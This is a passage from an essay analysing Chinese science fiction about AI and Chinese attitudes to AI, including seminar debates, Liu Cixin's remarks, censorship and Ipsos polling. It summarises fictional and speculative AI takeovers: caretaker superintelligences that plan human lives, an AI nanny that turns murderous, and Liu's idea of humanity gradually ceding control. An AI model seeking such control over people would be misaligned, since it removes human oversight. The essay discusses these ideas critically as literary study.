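Some years later Xia found that she could no longer write such stories. In *The AI Story Is Not Done*, she writes in the second person about an author who has missed her deadline. Early in the pandemic, alone in an American apartment, the author plays a game about an AI counselling program whose lines are read aloud by a human. She tries every ending, and none satisfies her. Later she listens to a presentation on AI and epidemic control and asks how the model would keep real people one metre apart in a queue. The presenter is polite but has no answer. Xia concludes that modellers keep only the attributes of people that they can handle, and that the questions they leave out then get no funding or students.

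She also objects to the plot editors expect from her, in which someone escapes a perfectly controlled world, and asks where the person would escape to. This is a serious difficulty for Sanfeng's programme, because an author who stays close to daily life has to leave the characters in it and can't use a super AI or a return to nature to end the plot.

### Chen Qiufan and the writing machine

Chen Qiufan has followed Sanfeng's advice more literally than most. *AI 2041*, which he wrote with the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee, contains ten stories and is half fiction and half technical explanation. Chen Qiufan (2025), in *人工智能时代的科幻创作*, describes several of the settings. In Mumbai, AI may strengthen or dissolve caste barriers. A Japanese story combines the Shinto idea that spirits live in all things with a new business in pop idols, and a Nigerian one is about deepfakes that prolong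 colonial power structures. In these summaries, the machines work more like institutions than like servants or rebels, and they affect people differently depending on where they live.

A book that pairs each story with a lesson clearly descends from popular-science fiction, although its readers are adults and its lessons include the harm AI can do. Chen also has a documented link to the early 1980s. In November 1981 Zheng Wenguang compared science fiction to a refracting mirror of real life and called the approach "science fiction realism". Chen took up the phrase in 2012 and has since acknowledged that Zheng used it first. This is the best single piece of evidence for Wu's claim, though Chen inherited an idea about what fiction is for, not one about robots in particular.

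*When literature meets AI* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Chen wrote his short story "The Magic Brush" with the Chinese model DeepSeek in the autumn of 2025, alternating sentences with it. Whenever it suggested a direction, he went the other way. The story's hero is a blocked writer who turns to an AI tool and discovers that it always offers the most probable words, whereas literature needs the unreasonable ones. "AI is an extremely powerful engine of mediocrity," Chen told an interviewer. He also calls it a mirror, because it shows him his own habits and lets him avoid them.

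Chen describes the process differently. He gave an AI a prompt about the "algorithmic dilemma" of future writers, and it returned fifteen outlines. One of them, in which human initiative and technology shape each other and change reality, became the structure of the story. He then developed the fictional world through repeated exchanges with the AI. Chen published this account in mid-2025, before the autumn in Zhu's report, so either Zhu has the date wrong or Chen worked on the story more than once. The two accounts are compatible if Chen accepted the AI's outline and then resisted its sentences. But in that case the story is weaker evidence that AI is mediocre than the quotation suggests, because the central idea came from the AI.

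### Is strong AI coming?

At the 2020 seminar, four novelists discussed strong AI, a machine mind that equals or surpasses the human mind in general. Baoshu would not rule it out, because AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, had convinced him that neural networks can get around the limits of human thinking. But he doubted that the methods of the day would produce strong AI, because they mostly imitated how people perceive and decide. He thought it might take a radically different design, with a kind of cognition unrelated to ours. AlphaGo fits poorly with this argument, because it started from human games and went beyond them. Systems descended from the methods he doubted have also advanced much further since 2020 than he seems to have expected.

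Fei Dao was more worried about values. He compared humans and AI to parents and children, since an AI takes its principles from the data that people feed it, and he held people responsible for choosing what to teach. He asked what would happen if an AI learned from the film *The Wandering Earth*, which contains both the calculation made by MOSS, the station computer, and the heroes' refusal to accept it. Both are human ideas, and the data alone do not settle which one the AI should copy. This may be why Fei Dao expects trust between humans and AI to be difficult even though one raises the other. Nummi finds a related problem in his story "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales", which she treats as a vision of AI that nobody can explain.

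Chen thought Fei Dao's point was mainly about otherness, the question of "us" and "them" that goes back to *Frankenstein*. He wanted people to use conversation with AI to see what their human-centred view hides. Xia looked at the economy. In her view, Čapek's robots stood for industrial labour, while the dream of strong AI expresses a post-industrial wish for emotional labour, for someone who can listen and understand. That describes her own Christopher better than it describes MOSS. The four writers had quite different kinds of AI in mind, and none of them gave a date for its arrival.

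### An heir to humanity?

By 2026 Liu Cixin was describing a machine takeover as already under way. *现实的引力与想象的边界* (Mi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records a public discussion in March in which he called the transfer of work and decisions to AI a road of no return. He said people first hand over repetitive tasks, then important ones. The AI might even give the power back if they asked, but by then they would neither want it nor know how to use it. He also thought that society might have to abandon the rule that those who don't work don't eat, and that living in technological comfort could itself be a trap.

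Chinese novelists have imagined such a guardian several times. In Han Song's *Red Star Over America* (2000), as Nummi describes it, China in 2066 has become a superpower by submitting to Amando, an AI that plans everyone's life and looks after their happiness. In Hao's "Humanity's Island", an AI called Zeus gives people brain implants that improve their intellect and suppress their emotions, and it tells a returning spaceship captain that free will is only the most probable decision. The latest example is Wang Jinkang's *行歌三叠*, which won first place among the novels at a science fiction competition in March 2026. *当AI安排好一切，人类会幸福吗* (Peng 彭, 2026) describes the novel's superintelligence, "Big Mama", under whose care people live in comfort and gradually lose their drive and sense of purpose. These machines rule by looking after people, so they derive from the obedient servant as much as from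 the rebel.

Liu worries less than Wang about losing control. "I have a strong affection for AI," he says in People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026). He argues that humans evolved to survive in the wilderness and will never spread beyond Earth with their present abilities. AI, he thinks, could carry civilisation further, into a future that "may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful". Someone who wants intelligence to explore the universe, whether or not it is human, can accept that future, but Hao, who calls for a return to "faith in the human itself", presumably could not.

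Liu has not settled what will happen to humans. In March, when another speaker proposed a fusion of human and machine, he suggested that this might be something people tell themselves for comfort. He compared AI to a fast train that passes without stopping, and asked what a small human addition could matter to a mind so far ahead. In October, he thought it likely that people and AI would merge, through brain-computer interfaces among other things. The difference depends on whether humans keep pace with AI, because merging makes sense only if both advance together. Chen Xi (2026), in *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*, reports a darker remark from the October interview. If AI passes the singularity, the point at which it rapidly outgrows human intelligence, while humans stay as they are, AI becomes the alien and survival becomes the first question.

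In March Liu also explained how he would now rewrite "The Wandering Earth". In the original story, humanity could either flee in ships or move the planet. He would add a third choice, to upload everyone to servers and fit the whole species into one small machine. In 1989 he had already written about uploaded minds having their own country, which lasted two hours.

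## Do Chinese stories imagine AI differently, and what do they show about Chinese attitudes?

A writer in any country could have added Liu's third choice, so it is hard to say what is Chinese about it. In the 2022 interview that Liberati and Wu published, Wu compared Chinese and American science fiction, but only in terms of what the genre was for in each country. He dates the American tradition to the 1920s and counts Robert A. Heinlein and L. Ron Hubbard, along with Campbell and Asimov, among the writers who hoped to make the genre a "real science" and influence society with it. He thinks the project partly failed but doesn't say how. The obvious example is dianetics, Hubbard's supposed science of the mind, which Campbell's magazine launched in 1950 and which later grew into Scientology. Wu says Chinese writers had little interest in founding a science and struggled instead to separate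 their genre from popular science.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The four men Wu names made their reputations in the 1930s and 1940s. The leading figure of the 1920s was Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926 and wanted its stories to teach readers science. So American science fiction also began as something like popular-science fiction, although the policy was set by a publisher, and writers who disliked it could publish elsewhere.

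The comparison also does not show that the machines differ, because writers can disagree about the purpose of robot stories and still imagine the same robot. Wei Yahua, for example, used Asimov's rules for the android wife in his fiction.

### The argument from philosophy

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute China Center, makes a fuller case that Chinese attitudes to AI differ from Western ones. (She is not the literary scholar Song who wrote about Liu Cixin.) She wrote the chapter on Chinese philosophy in *Imagining AI*, and in an essay, *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she asks why AI as a threat to human existence has caused less panic in China than in the West.

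Song's first answer concerns the place of human beings. The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, treats heaven, earth and man as the basic constituents of the universe. Confucians and Daoists adopted this view, in which people belong to nature and flourish by following its laws, and Buddhists hold all sentient beings equal. People who never put humanity at the top should be less shocked by a more intelligent being. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, and a digital mind could be another kind of super-being. Song adds that the *I Ching* presents constant change as normal, so an uncertain future looks less like a problem to correct. All three schools also begin with self-cultivation, which leads many Chinese philosophers to locate the danger in human conduct. In their view, people who are not ethically reflective cannot build moral machines.

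Song qualifies this argument a good deal. Confucian scholars seem to her the most alarmed of the philosophers, because robots that care for the old threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. Respect for nature can also be a reason to restrain AI, since AI isn't a natural development. She adds that a human-centred outlook is still common in industrialising China. Many of the calm philosophers doubt that machine intelligence will ever exceed human intelligence, which is a different and rather human-centred reason for staying calm.

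The old texts also support opposing attitudes. An article in Big Think notes that early followers of the schools Song relies on often criticized machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic whose author she cites on adapting to change, a traveller recommends a labour-saving device to a gardener who waters his plants from a jar. The gardener answers that people who use machines end up with machine hearts. A workshop that the Berggruen Institute describes in *AI Narratives* started from the idea that Confucian and Daoist traditions have stayed "sticky" through 150 years of imported thought. That is plausible, but a tradition that includes both the immortals and the gardener is little help in predicting how people who inherit it will respond to robots.

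### The debate on Chineseness

Song writes mainly about philosophers. At the 2020 seminar, which the Berggruen Institute summarised, novelists were asked about Chineseness, or what, if anything, makes a story Chinese beyond its language and setting.

Baoshu came closest to saying that Chinese science fiction has a distinctly Chinese quality. He found in it a grand sense of history and connections to lineage, filial piety (the duty of children to their parents) and the heavenly Tao, the moral order of the cosmos. He meant this as a description of what writers happen to do and didn't want it to become a rule. Xia Jia denied that there is any essential Chineseness and traced the differences to China's particular experience of modernisation, including a revolution in which weak and marginal groups became active agents. Fei Dao pointed out that foreign science fiction had long left China out of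 its futures, so Chinese writers had their own country's future to worry about.

Chen Qiufan said that his whole generation began by imitating Western authors, and that their stories remain within the Western tradition despite the occasional Chinese element. He considered adding Chinese symbols and expressions laboured and superficial. He thought a truly Chinese order of science and technology might be new, though he didn't describe one. Hao Jingfang expected writers who are true to their own experience to produce national characteristics without trying. Her claim is hard to test, since any sincere story by a Chinese author would confirm it.

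At the China Science Fiction Convention in March 2026, Liu told Huanqiu that Chinese and Western science fiction are far more alike than different, because they describe a future that everybody faces. He said he doesn't deliberately emphasise "Chinese characteristics" in his work.

Gu Shi's recent *Ze Cheng* shows why the two sides can disagree about the same story. According to China Daily's *China's young sci-fi authors share future visions* (2026), the story turns Da Yu, the legendary hero who tamed the floods, into the AI core of a city's emergency system during climate disasters. The name and the flood come from Chinese myth, but the conflict between a machine's decisions and human ethics could take place in a city outside China.

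Writers face some outside pressure to make their stories sound Chinese. Huang cites a 1991 essay in *Science Fiction World* by the Taiwanese writer Lü Yingzhong, who called for a "Chinese-style" science fiction that would draw on classical literature but also consider what Western readers are used to. Huang objects that this style deliberately makes Chinese culture exotic and so depends on a Western idea of what is normal. Conn's *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction* similarly describes authors who must respond to Western assumptions about China for foreigners to understand them at all. In the same issue of *SFRA Review*, the French translator Gwennaël Gaffric says that publishers ask for "Chinese" dystopias, of which there are few. Foreign readers may therefore get a selection that confirms their expectation that Chinese science fiction is different.

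### Optimistic robots?

If Song is right, Chinese stories should be more relaxed about intelligent machines. In *中国网络科幻小说的机器人叙事与伦理构建*, Bao Yuanfu and Chen Tianlan (2024) make a similar claim about long Chinese novels serialized online. They describe Western robot stories as wary and somewhat pessimistic, under the influence of theology, and Chinese ones as optimistic about technology, with people and robots working together. In *Died on Mars* (2018), for example, an astronaut trades jokes with a robot called Old Cat, which does the heavy labour and helps people in trouble.

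The article offers two explanations. One is a tradition of treating neighbours kindly. The other is that, because foreign invasions repeatedly interrupted China's modernisation, people there are confident about technology and have underestimated how it can turn against them. The second is more persuasive because it allows for attitudes changing as the country does, and the article describes Chinese and Western ethical views as converging in the online novels.

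But the article contradicts itself on the main point. It says that Chinese science fiction seldom shows robots in evil rebellion, but also that conflict, hostility and war between humans and machines are the mainstream of online robot fiction. Its examples include a robot legion, an AI nanny who turns murderous when her employers refuse to accept her as human, and an AI called Lei that awakens while humanity is fighting an alien race. Lei later becomes an ally, and humans usually win or make peace. The optimism may therefore lie in the happy endings, which are common in popular serials everywhere.

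### Two household robots

Huang compares Hao's "The Question of Love" with Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). In both stories, a robot works for a family, and humans insist that it can never be one of them.

Asimov's robot, Andrew, is an artist and inventor who wants the law to recognise him as human. He designs artificial organs, which people adopt so widely that their bodies come to resemble his. A committee chairman warns him that the public will remember this as a plot to turn people into robots. The World Court finally bases the distinction between humans and robots on the brain, which is cellular in humans but made of platinum and iridium in Andrew. Andrew gives up his immortality, and on his two-hundredth birthday the world declares him a man.

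The son of the family tells Hao's butler, Chen Da, that he is a machine and always will be, but Chen Da has no wish for human feelings. In Pantheon, the online community of the "gods", he feels his boundaries dissolve, and human conversation seems limited by comparison. Huang concludes that Asimov's machines grow more human as they advance, whereas Hao's grow less human.

This is roughly the opposite of what Song's argument would predict. The American story moves towards fusing people and machines, while the Chinese one keeps them apart and treats emotion as the essence of being human. Baoshu's story fits the argument better because it is about filial ties. The son's grievance is that a robot has taken his place beside his father, and Song remarks that Confucians worry most about the family. But Asimov's Andrew also stays attached to one family for generations, so a story about lineage doesn't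 have to draw on Confucianism.

A single pair of stories can't establish a national pattern. These two are also 41 years apart, and Huang attributes their contrast to the writers' circumstances. Asimov was tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers, which he called the "Frankenstein complex", while Hao was worried about a society that reduces people to data. An American writing in 2017 might well have shared her worry. The stories aren't independent either, because Hao's refers to Asimov's Three Laws. Still, the pair counts against the idea that a Chinese author will naturally be more at ease with superior machines.

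### From pseudoscience to state support

Officials, editors and customers all influence what gets published, so even a clear pattern in the stories would not show whose attitudes it reflected. Their influence has changed a great deal since the 1980s, when, Wu says, the government saw science fiction as a way of spreading pseudoscience.

In Wu's account, public attitudes to science fiction changed first. Between 1990 and 2010, people in China began to see it as good literature. He and his colleagues ran a project on science fiction and "national independent innovation", using examples from NASA and DARPA, the American military's research agency, to show what the genre could do. Then Liu's *The Three-Body Problem* attracted technology companies and their chief executives, and in 2015 it won the Hugo Award, the best-known international prize in the field. In 2017 the government began to support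 science fiction directly, including by organising an annual convention.

Wu is part of the history he describes. According to Cremin (2023), in *SUSTech scholars participate in 81st Worldcon*, his centre at SUSTech works on the annual report about the science fiction industry with a research body under the China Association for Science and Technology. By 2026 he was also deputy director of the China Science Fiction Research Center. He is well informed about official support but unlikely to dwell on its drawbacks.

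The official purpose has changed too. 科技日报 (2026), the *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes a guide to science fiction education that came out at the convention of May 2023. The guide aims to arouse curiosity, develop imagination, creativity and critical thinking, and help train innovative talent for the future. At the World Science Fiction Convention in Chengdu that October, Wu similarly said that such education should stimulate imagination and emotion instead of following a fixed model for teaching scientific knowledge. This is a victory for the side he took in the old quarrel with popular science, but the genre is still expected to serve the country, now by helping to produce inventors.

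Han Song remembers the same turning point differently. In a conversation with Gaffric in *SFRA Review*, the translator Loïc Aloisio reports Han's view that authors were fairly free before 2015 because officials didn't read them. After Liu won the Hugo, officials started paying attention, and censorship and self-censorship increased. Han keeps a store of unpublished stories on his computer. The English version of Ma Boyong's "The City of Silence", a story about censorship, is closer to what he intended than the Chinese one. Gaffric adds that officials told writers to praise the "Chinese dream", the government's slogan for national revival, and that dystopias have particular trouble with the censors.

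Wu's and Han's accounts can both be true, since a government can pay for a genre and monitor it at the same time. Together they mean a lack of frightening government AIs in Chinese books would be weak evidence that Chinese people don't fear them. Gaffric warns against the opposite mistake of reading every story as a coded message for or against the regime. For example, readers can take Hao's "Folding Beijing" as a criticism of China or of how cities everywhere separate the classes.

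The market matters at least as much. Huanqiu, citing the annual study, reports that the industry took in 126.1 billion yuan in 2025. Games brought in 77.9 billion and reading only 5.2 billion, about four per cent, so a critic who studies novels is looking at a small part of what audiences pay for. Foreign works also influence the novels. Several of the near-future stories the seminar discussed follow *Black Mirror*, and their gloom may owe more to British television than to the Chinese public mood.

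### What people tell pollsters

Surveys measure attitudes more directly. Ipsos, a polling company, questioned 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and whether such products and services made them excited. Malay Mail (2026) gives these results:

| | More benefits than drawbacks | Excited |
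|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 83% |
| Average of 32 countries | 55% | 51% |
| Western Europe | 44% | 38% |
| United States | 38% | 33% |

The gap between China and the West in attitudes to AI is large. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that only 29% of people in Britain were excited about AI, while 62% were nervous, compared with an average of 50%.

The survey's questions are about products and services, so they don't test Song's claim about existential risk. Someone can enjoy a translation app and still fear a machine that surpasses humanity. An online poll in China also mostly reaches people in cities with good internet access, who may be keener on AI than the rest of the country.

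Attitudes across Asia don't follow the old philosophies either. In Ipsos's (2026) regional results, 76% of people in mostly Muslim Indonesia were excited about AI, as were 79% in India. Japan, with its long Buddhist and Confucian history, showed comparatively little excitement and little nervousness. Economic hopes match these attitudes better. In China, 77% expected more use of AI to improve the economy, as did 65% in India, while in Australia and New Zealand, where most people were nervous, more expected harm than good. This is only a correlation, and it fits poorly in South Korea, where 74% were excited although 55% expected AI to make the job market worse.

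Attitudes also change faster than philosophical traditions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Tradition can't explain changes over three years, though it could still explain part of the remaining gap between countries.

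The best-known recent fiction is much gloomier about AI than the Chinese public. In China 83% are excited about AI, yet Hao wrote about a cold butler and Wang Jinkang about a smothering "Big Mama", which suggests that novels don't simply express majority opinion. The fiction is closer to another finding, that 79% in China don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in any of the Asia-Pacific markets that Ipsos compared. Liu's forecast that people will hand over one task after another describes much the same behaviour carried further. Only the survey shows how many people rely on something they distrust, but a novelist can explore why.

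### Future literature

Wu has recently come to doubt that science fiction is still the right form for such subjects. At the 2026 convention he told Huanqiu that researchers study producers and neglect consumers, that too little of the work is original, and that nobody agrees on the industry's boundaries. His deepest worry was that technology is changing so quickly that traditional science fiction can no longer fully express the changes in social structure and human experience.

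He therefore proposed "future literature" (*weilai wenxue*). He said people usually take science fiction to mean stories about technology, whereas future literature would deal with changes in society, technology, the age and people themselves. His model is the great literature of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when novelists described industrialisation and its social conflicts. He thinks Chinese writers may have a similar opportunity now, and wants them to show the sharp contradiction between the "productive forces" and the "relations of production", Marx's terms for a society's technical capacities and for the arrangements of ownership and work around them. AI that can do most jobs in a society that still distributes income through jobs would be a clear example, though it isn't Wu's.

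The diagnosis has some support. Xia had already found that the usual AI plots no longer satisfied her, and Liu said at the same convention that science fiction may fall behind the times. But the proposal is so broad that it seems to exclude little. The novelists Wu admires were mostly realists who wrote about their own day, and Chen's "science fiction realism" already includes much of the rest of what Wu proposes. The proposal is also surprising because Wu once explained science fiction as the writing of people whom modernisation pushes to the margins, and he now wants a literature at the centre of national life.

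Wu has said less in public about writing with AI than Chen or Liu has. According to Huanqiu, the industry report he presented in 2025 found that AI-generated material was an effective way to cut costs in very short science fiction dramas, of which 169 appeared in 2024. Liu went further in 2026, arguing that a language model recombines existing language much as a human author does, so it need not narrow literature and might even extend it.

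Wu is still writing science fiction, now with local government support. Huanqiu reported in 2026 that he was at Guangming Science City, a research district in Shenzhen, plotting the last part of a trilogy with two co-authors, Chen Yuehong and Yin Di. They discussed topics ranging from the social effects of AI to the ethics of immortality. The three have also worked on a science fiction play about ethical questions, which they hoped to stage there the same year.
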